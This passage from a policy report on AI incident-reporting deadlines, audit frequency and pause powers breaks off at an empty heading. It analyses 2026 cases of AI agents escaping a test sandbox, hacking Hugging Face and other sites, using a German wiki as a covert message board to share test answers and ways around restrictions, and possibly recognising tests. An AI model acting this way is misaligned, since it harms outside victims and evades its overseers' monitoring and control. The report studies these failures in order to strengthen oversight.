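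Written reasons can become a formality, and an official can renew a delay as easily as grant one. Requiring a more senior official to sign each renewal would help. So would a rule that containment begins if nobody signs, because officials could still delay containment, but not by doing nothing.

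## The case for faster incident reporting

Written reasons for a delay help only if someone who can challenge them can read them. By early July 2026, OpenAI's staff had ample evidence that agents were getting onto the internet, but Hugging Face, which the agents broke into within about a week, had none. Supporters of faster incident reporting want such evidence shared sooner, because a regulator cannot question a decision it has not heard about, and a company has no reason to change its passwords if it does not know it is at risk.

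Reporting also burdens developers less than pausing does. A developer that halts a test loses computing time and may miss a launch date, while a short notice takes a few hours to write and doesn't interrupt the work. False alarms therefore do less harm, so lawmakers can require a report on much weaker evidence than they would need to require a pause.

In the invented case of the misconfigured agents, the reviewer delivered the finding on day 22 and the committee debated it until day 67. If the company had had to notify a regulator within 72 hours, the regulator would have known by day 25, 55 days before an agent did any damage. The notice would not have fixed anything, but a committee that has to explain itself to a regulator might take less than 45 days to decide.

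Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that in the longer term, reports of real incidents would give both sides of the argument about AI risk some evidence. Developers know far more than governments about what their models do, and may be reluctant to disclose failures.

### The legal deadlines

In July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring them. The EU's AI Act sets a general reporting standard for models with "systemic risk", its term for the most powerful ones, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days.

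| Rule | What the developer must report | Start event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | None specified | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer becomes aware | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The developer becomes aware | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
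| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the danger | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incidents | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Critical safety incidents | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours |

Press accounts sometimes confuse the EU AI Act's reporting rules. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes limits of 15 days and two days to Article 55, which sets no deadline in days. Article 73 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to report to national authorities.

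Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the EU rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the European regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident, and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

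The attack on Hugging Face apparently met none of these definitions. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the deception might count, but the increased risk of catastrophe would be hard to establish because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

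### The deadlines applied to July 2026

Even if all these rules had been in force that summer and had covered the attack, the date of the report would still have depended on which event counted as the discovery.

| Start event | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: staff see agents on the internet | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: responders investigate an alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
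| 5 July: responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Counting from 20 July, OpenAI was faster than any of these deadlines required. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day, although a public statement is not a report to a regulator. California's 24-hour limit would have expired on 21 July, and it would not have applied anyway because nobody's life was in danger. Neither OpenAI's disclosures nor a report within any of these deadlines could have protected Hugging Face, because the attack had ended a week earlier.

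The event that starts the reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. Cutting the limit from 15 days to 72 hours would have brought the report forward by 12 days, while counting from 27 June instead of 20 July would have brought it forward by 23. With both changes, a regulator would have received a report 11 days before the agents compromised Hugging Face.

But in June the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI, so a rule that depends on harm would not have required a report. GovAI wants compulsory reporting to include near misses, meaning failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. It also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.

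A report in June might have helped most inside OpenAI, whose leaders did not yet know about the agents' message board. If the law had required OpenAI to notify a regulator, the news would probably have reached a lawyer or a senior manager, who might have asked why the test was still running.

### Does the AI Act cover unreleased models?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer never meant to release, such as the main one behind the Hugging Face attack. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply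 to models still in testing.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers' obligations run from the start of the model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that a model may fall under the Act even if the company never releases it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

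The Commission's wording works well for a model headed for release, because training is an early stage in the life of a product. It is harder to apply to a research model that never becomes a product. But excluding internal models would leave out some of the most dangerous ones. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than those on sale, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards, as they did in OpenAI's hacking test.

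California has largely avoided this dispute. SB 53 requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. Legislators therefore evidently expected such cases. The obstacle in California is the amount of harm the law's definition of an incident requires.

### RubyGems, the German wiki and the Australian portal

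Several incidents that came to light in September 2026 tested how developers interpret their duty to report. The first to become public concerned DSEwiki, a nearly dormant German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents had used it as a message board for about two months, sharing answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions in some 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*.

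OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published their findings. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, which is when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the European code, which does set deadlines, but accepts that the incident, in which the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

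Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident to the EU. According to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that a report about the website had arrived, but did not disclose when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported it. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying "We have indeed received an incident report", which could conceivably refer to the earlier report on Hugging Face. Since journalists were asking about the wiki, Reuters' version seems more likely. But outsiders don't know when OpenAI filed, so they can't tell whether it did so without undue delay.

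OpenAI filed no report on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. Soares treats the missing report as a failure to submit a required one, but Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one.

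*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, and that the company waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government, in an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

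A European deadline might not have helped the Australians, because reports under the EU code go to the AI Office and national authorities. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed an agreement with it. But a warning sent that way would be slow to reach the owner of a hacked website. A duty to warn the victim directly would have been more useful.

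### Slow detection

A deadline that runs from discovery puts no pressure on developers to discover incidents. Under California's 15-day limit, a developer that noticed an escaped agent after one day and reported it on day 17 would be a day late. A developer that took 100 days to notice and reported on day 115 would comply, even though its report came 98 days later than the first developer's. The rule therefore gives developers a mild incentive not to look too hard for incidents.

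The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* similarly argues that nobody responsible for monitoring the agents had caught them on the wiki. This may be unfair to OpenAI's staff. The researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had noticed the activity and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI found the problem before the outsiders did, but only after the agents had been active for up to two months. That delay would not have broken any of the deadlines above.

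Lawmakers could count the deadline from when a competent developer ought to have noticed the incident. A regulator would then have to prove what competence required, which could take longer than the incident lasted. Requiring developers to monitor for incidents would be simpler. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the European code already lists public forums among the places a developer may monitor after a model's release. But the code offers this as one possible method, so a developer can choose another.

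California's law has a smaller gap that would be easy to fix. A report must include the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, so the official who receives the report cannot tell from the required information whether it was filed on time.

### What regulators do with a report

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office, which exercises this power, can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In serious cases, it can also restrict or recall a model. Lena objects that developers do not have to disclose their choices as choices, such as a decision to stop testing. The same applies to a decision to let a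 test continue, which an investigator of the June alert would most want to understand.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. The requests covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has also set up a channel for whistleblowers, who could alert it to incidents that companies have not reported.

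In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises press reports, the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

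*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) calls this an investigation, as do Fischer and Presta, but that may overstate what has happened. A request for information is an early step. The subjects Virkkunen listed match those of the August requests, so it is unclear whether the two companies received a second set. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the companies.

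The first formal requests came 34 days after OpenAI's public disclosure, more than twice the longest reporting deadline in any of these laws. The Commission could not have used its new powers for the first 12 of those days. Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs more resources and expertise to act immediately.

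Article 55 sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond to a report, and California's law sets none for the state. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and it or the attorney general may then pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The only date the reporting provision sets for the office is for an anonymised annual summary of incidents, which begins in 2027. A developer could report a dangerous fault within 24 hours and hear nothing for a year without anyone breaching that provision.

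Regulators could have five days to acknowledge a report, say whether they want the developer to contain the problem, and name the official handling the case. They would not have to reach a conclusion by then. This would at least keep reports from going unanswered, as OpenAI's May sighting did.

### Objections to reporting duties

OpenAI's complaint about unclear standards has some basis. Under the state laws, a developer may have to establish that a model acted deceptively and that the risk of catastrophe has increased before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because reports are meant to help people find out such things. They would require reports of information that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security.

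"Unexpected" is not much more precise than "deceptive", however. It would be easier to apply a list of observable events, such as an agent reaching the internet against instructions or using credentials that nobody gave it. OpenAI is already drawing up such a list for its own staff, and legislators could borrow from it. Their list would go out of date as agents found new ways to misbehave, so a regulator would need the power to add to it.

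A lower threshold would also produce many more reports. If one in a thousand of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag were a near miss, Anthropic alone would file about 100 reports a week with an office that has 36 people to evaluate models. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers combine less urgent cases in periodic reports. That seems sensible for patterns of minor misbehaviour, but it would have been too slow for the June alert.

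Another objection is that early reports are often wrong. For example, OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face did not match what outside investigators later found. The Commission wants speed, but its spokesperson also said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take, and it can fine them for supplying incomplete information. A cautious lawyer might therefore hold the report back until every detail is certain, which is roughly why OpenAI kept the Australian government waiting.

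Most of this conflict would disappear if the developer sent a brief notice at once and a full report after dealing with the incident. California already asks for only a short, plain description and allows developers to amend it later. Arnold and Llerena support a brief first notice where fuller reporting would interfere with repairs, though they think many incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, could have been reported on a more relaxed timetable. They are right about the lessons for policy, which could wait a few weeks, but Hugging Face needed to know at once that agents had its credentials. The deadline for warning a victim should therefore be much shorter than the deadline for explaining the cause.

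Compulsory reporting could also make companies less open. Once a law defines what they must disclose, they may keep quiet about everything else, and a candid report can lead to lawsuits. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. Legislators have tried to reduce these fears. Under the European code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. But if reports are confidential, other developers and possible victims may never see the warning.

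Voluntary disclosure has a poor record, so there may be little to lose by pressing companies to report faster. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Representative Pat Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face incident. A voluntary system also penalises honesty, because the companies that reveal the most attract the most scrutiny. GovAI proposes trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports. If that protection covered only reports filed within 72 hours, companies would have a reason to report embarrassing findings quickly.

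## The case for continuous review

A reporting deadline starts only once somebody has noticed a problem. Audits are supposed to find problems, but an auditor describes a company as it was during the visit, and AI developers keep training new models and giving agents new tools, permissions and work. By the time directors or regulators read the audit, it may describe a system that is no longer in use. Supporters of continuous review therefore want automatic checks that run all the time and a new review whenever something important changes.

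An out-of-date audit can also reassure people and so delay action. Silicon Valley Bank's earlier satisfactory rating had this effect in 2021, when officials postponed its downgrade.

Continuous review would mainly speed up detection. In the invented case of the misconfigured agents, an automatic check that caught the error within a day, instead of after 20, would have saved 19 of the 100 days. The repair would then have been complete on day 81, one day after the agent did its damage, so the committee would also have had to work slightly faster to prevent it.

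### How much a model changes between reviews

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study from the evaluator METR, found that time horizons on largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If *D* is the doubling time and *L* the length of the review cycle, the time horizon grows between two reviews by a factor of

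2^(*L*/*D*)

| Review cycle | Growth in time horizon between reviews |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times |

Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. At this pace of progress, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports. To keep that growth below 50%, a company would need a review about every two months. If progress became twice as fast, it would need one about every month.

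The time auditors spend writing also makes their evidence older. Suppose they collect evidence every three months and need another three to publish it. Just before each new audit appears, readers are relying on evidence that is six months old, and the growth since then is 3.2 times. Publishing at once would cut that to 1.8 times, while auditing twice as often with the same three-month wait would cut it only to about 2.4.

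The calculation needs only the doubling time, which is the more robust part of METR's work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. A doubling time 10% shorter would raise a year's growth from 10 times to about 13, and one 10% longer would lower it to about 8. The doubling time could also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

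However, equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

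A time horizon measures a model's capability, but danger also depends on how the model behaves, what it can reach and how good the safeguards are. A model whose horizon has grown tenfold is therefore not ten times as dangerous. A company that improved its safeguards faster than its models could be safer at the end of the year than at the start. The growth rate matters most for audits that conclude a model is too weak to do something harmful. An auditor who reached that conclusion a year ago tested a much weaker model than the ones in use today.

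### The August risk report and its correction

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of how quickly outside reviewers can correct a company. Anthropic published a risk report in August, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered on the 14th. One question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's threshold for automated AI research centers on a doubled pace of progress, so it mattered whether the speedup was above or below a factor of two.

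*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than double in the public version, and was less definite in the private one. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

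In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, at least 83 days after the risk report and 113 days after 15 July. At METR's general rate, time horizons double in about that time. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

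An earlier correction was also slow. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the equivalent part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions. It objected that a staff survey on the use of AI was too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. Readers of both reports therefore waited more than two months for the main outside criticism.

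METR's autumn assessment involved much more than rereading the August text. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, along with test scores for unreleased models. It neither requested nor received access to those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

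The main public evidence of acceleration is a composite score from many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. After also weighing non-public evidence, most of the team settled on "about twice as fast", but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration.

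Anthropic's employees also estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight because researchers who prepare an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the computers to run it. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the two figures are more consistent than they seem. New ideas are only one source of progress, and finding them takes more than researchers' labour, so on a simple model AI would have to make researchers four to nine times faster to double the overall pace. The required speedup grows as the easier ideas run out.

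The assessment's clearest support for continuous review comes from its use of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump and then continued at its old pace. The internal models' scores rule out that reading. An auditor who visited only for product launches would probably have missed the change or noticed it much later.

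But outsiders have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress ask to see the full version. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, used only the public text and still concluded, four days before Anthropic's announcement, that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold. Evidently, even a heavily redacted review can be useful if it comes in time.

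More frequent reviews would not have settled whether the August figure was above or below two, because the uncertainty was far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. But they could have corrected the wording sooner. Readers could have had the more cautious phrase in August without continuous review if METR had compared the public and private versions once, before Anthropic published.

### When the audited model disappears

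Companies that buy access to AI models find it harder to keep audits current because the supplier can change the model without telling them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. Its subject is fairness in investment decisions, which is quite different from hacking or weapons, but it is one of the few studies to repeat the same audit after a year.

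Facchini built a system in which a language model read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 on models from five providers, making 248,400 requests in all.

Within a year, providers had retired two of the four models in the first round and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini used to reach it. The fourth was still available under its old name, but the extra money it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of the 2025 amount. The successors of the missing models favoured the same founders, but by different amounts. One did so mainly when deciding whether to invest, which an auditor looking only at the sums might have missed.

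The paper distinguishes two causes. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for instance by adjusting a safety filter or a default setting. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model. The customer may keep using the same name and see nothing in the answers to show that the audit no longer applies. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and gave less than they promised in both cases Facchini could check. New York City, by comparison, lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

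Facchini proposes auditing a model again when it changes, rather than on a fixed schedule, and requiring providers to announce those changes. Every answer would include the version of the model that produced it, so that customers could tell whether the audited version was still in use. Auditors would also test whole families of models, because some faults persist from one model to the next.

This last proposal rests on a result that somewhat weakens the case against relying on old audits. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 of the study's model runs, and in the final round it held for 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. Someone who had read the 2025 audit would have correctly expected a bias in 2026 but misjudged its size. It seems reasonable to treat an old warning as valid until someone shows the problem is gone, and to discard an old assurance of safety more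 quickly. The evidence on version drift is thin, though, because only one model was still available to test under its original name.

A frontier developer is in a better position than Facchini's investor because it decides when its own models change. It can therefore warn an auditor beforehand, and it has little excuse for letting an audit lapse unnoticed.

### Periodic, event-driven and continuous audits

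Few people propose reviewing everything continuously. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers an in-house team that would report to the board instead of to the managers it inspects. The paper compares annual audits, audits two to four times a year, rapid reviews at short notice and continuous auditing, and argues for auditing different areas at different frequencies.

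Their reason is that audit results go out of date at different speeds. Conclusions about a model's abilities and safeguards expire fastest, because people find new ways around the safeguards and developers change the models. Access controls, logs and monitoring systems change more slowly. Rules about who may approve a release or stop a project change least, so an annual review may be enough for them. The tests that need repeating most often are also the most expensive and disruptive.

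*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar division for outside auditors:

| Type of audit | What prompts it | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | A date | Governance and safety culture | Changes between visits go unseen |
| Event-driven | A new release or serious incident | Major changes | Somebody has to recognise the event and tell the auditor |
| Continuous | Nothing, since automatic checks always run | Settings and model behaviour that change quickly | It covers only what the checks can measure, and people must deal with the alerts |

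Event-driven audits have the advantage of becoming more frequent when a company releases models more often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. If the interval fell to 55 days, an auditor who came for every release would come twice as often, without a rule change.

But a public release is often too late to start an audit. An audit tied to releases would never have examined the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. METR used a better date at Anthropic, the day a model became available to most employees. Other useful triggers would be giving agents access to a new internal service, or restarting a test after a security incident. An audit before OpenAI's restart on 7 July might at least have found that several teams had seen parts of the same problem.

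*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that each conclusion state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. An auditor might, for example, approve a sandbox on condition that agents inside it cannot reach the internet or exchange messages. Such an approval of OpenAI's sandbox would have lapsed in late May, when staff saw agents doing both. OpenAI would then have had to justify further testing. The staff who saw the breach would have needed to know that it ended the approval, so auditors would have to tell engineers as well as the board about these conditions.

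Continuous checks can fail in the same way if nobody has to act on them. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did not change their priorities even after the Federal Reserve's surveillance team flagged the bank's unrealised losses. When new data contradict an old conclusion, somebody in a continuous system needs to be able to reopen it and change the schedule.

### California's proposals for verifiers and auditors

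SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would in its original form have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. This would give developers a strong reason to invite reviewers in and keep their certificates valid. It would also make an outdated certificate more harmful than an ordinary outdated audit, because an injured person might lose a case because of tests that no longer described the model. The certifying organisations would therefore need to withdraw certificates promptly when models changed.

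AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it easier to find an auditor and to exclude a bad one, but it would not determine how often auditors examine a frontier developer or how soon the developer must respond.

### Staff time and the shortage of auditors

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that frequent audits create friction for safety teams as well as for model developers. The people who can explain a model to an auditor are often the ones who would otherwise be making it safer. Tests of a model's abilities cause the most friction because they require scarce specialists and secure access, and repeating them may delay a release.

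This is a good argument for automating routine checks and letting auditors reuse evidence the company already collects, but a weaker one against reviewing more often. A company that has to gather a year's records for one large audit may lose more time than one whose systems save the same records every day.

Finding enough auditors may be harder. On its page for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its limited capacity may delay measurements of new models or lead it to skip some releases. Its assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. Repeating that every quarter at six companies would take about 660 person-weeks a year, or some 14 full-time people. That is not many for an industry of this size, but they would need to understand frontier research well enough to challenge the people doing it, and they would cover only one risk.

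*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them, so that the profession can grow without becoming careless. AI could also do some of the auditing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 already includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, although a Claude model is not an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe. AI is well suited to comparing permissions with a list or searching logs, but METR failed to get a single useful evaluation out of the models, which suggests that people will have to keep deciding what to test, at least for now.

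### Access and independence

An auditor who comes every week but sees little may be no better informed than one who comes once a year. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. The evaluators relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could then review and edit their summary.

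Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an audit needs. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. When the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than seeing the model's internal workings. But internal access was decisive when they had to detect whether a developer had passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. When the task was to catch lies by language models, access to one internal layer brought most of the benefit.

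The first two experiments used small, specially trained classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. Still, they suggest that more tests from outside are enough for an auditor who trusts the company's data, but that an auditor who needs to rule out deception by the company has to look inside. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the best current practice at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

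Deep access carries a different danger, because an auditor who works in a company's offices all year gets to know its staff, depends on their goodwill and may begin to see problems as they do. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and states on its website that these companies have also given it access to models and free use of them. A company can influence an evaluator without paying it, because it can choose not to invite the evaluator back.

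The terms can vary considerably even between two reviews of the same document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the reviews METR published 16 days later, its staff had extensive internal data and an explicit right to disclose redactions. Companies should not be able to set new terms for each review. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms, public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a developer. A company with a resident auditor could also bring in a different firm every year or two to check the resident's work, which is one reason to keep some periodic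 audits.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing models more often is of limited use if they can tell when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass a monthly audit as easily as an annual one. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August assessment, warning that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

Continuous review offers a partial answer, because monitors can examine what agents do during real work rather than in a test. If a model mistakes that work for a test, it may behave better. Monitoring also covers internal use, where a developer's strongest models may work for months before the public hears of them. But it usually finds misconduct after it has happened, and it may miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

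Monitors therefore need auditing too. METR has run exercises to find weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. Companies could repeat such exercises whenever they deploy a new model, since a monitor that caught the previous model's misbehaviour may miss the new model's. A month without alerts is reassuring only if someone has recently staged the behaviour that should trigger an alert and confirmed that it did.

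## The case for compulsory pauses and shutdown powers

Even a well-tested monitor usually alerts staff only after an agent has begun to misbehave, and the agent may keep working while they investigate. Supporters of compulsory pauses want the developer to stop the activity first and investigate afterwards. They also want an outside authority to have the power to force a pause.

The argument is strongest where a failure can do its damage before an investigation finishes. The run on Silicon Valley Bank took two days, and OpenAI's agents read stored secrets while responders were still dealing with the alert. An investigator who needs a week to establish the facts is little help in such cases, however good the report. Halting a harmless test for that week delays the developer, but the developer can't undo a break-in at another company.

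In the invented case, the company could have disconnected its agents on day 22, but its committee had a product launch to protect. A regulator would not have that conflict of interest, and a legal duty to stop would also bind competitors. Without such a duty, developers decide for themselves whether to pause, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training and Anthropic did when it dropped its general commitment to pause.

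*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, gives another reason. Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that AI is changing from a technology that answers questions into one that acts, for example by carrying out financial transactions or controlling transport. People can ignore a bad answer, but an action may do damage before anyone reviews it.

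### California's proposals

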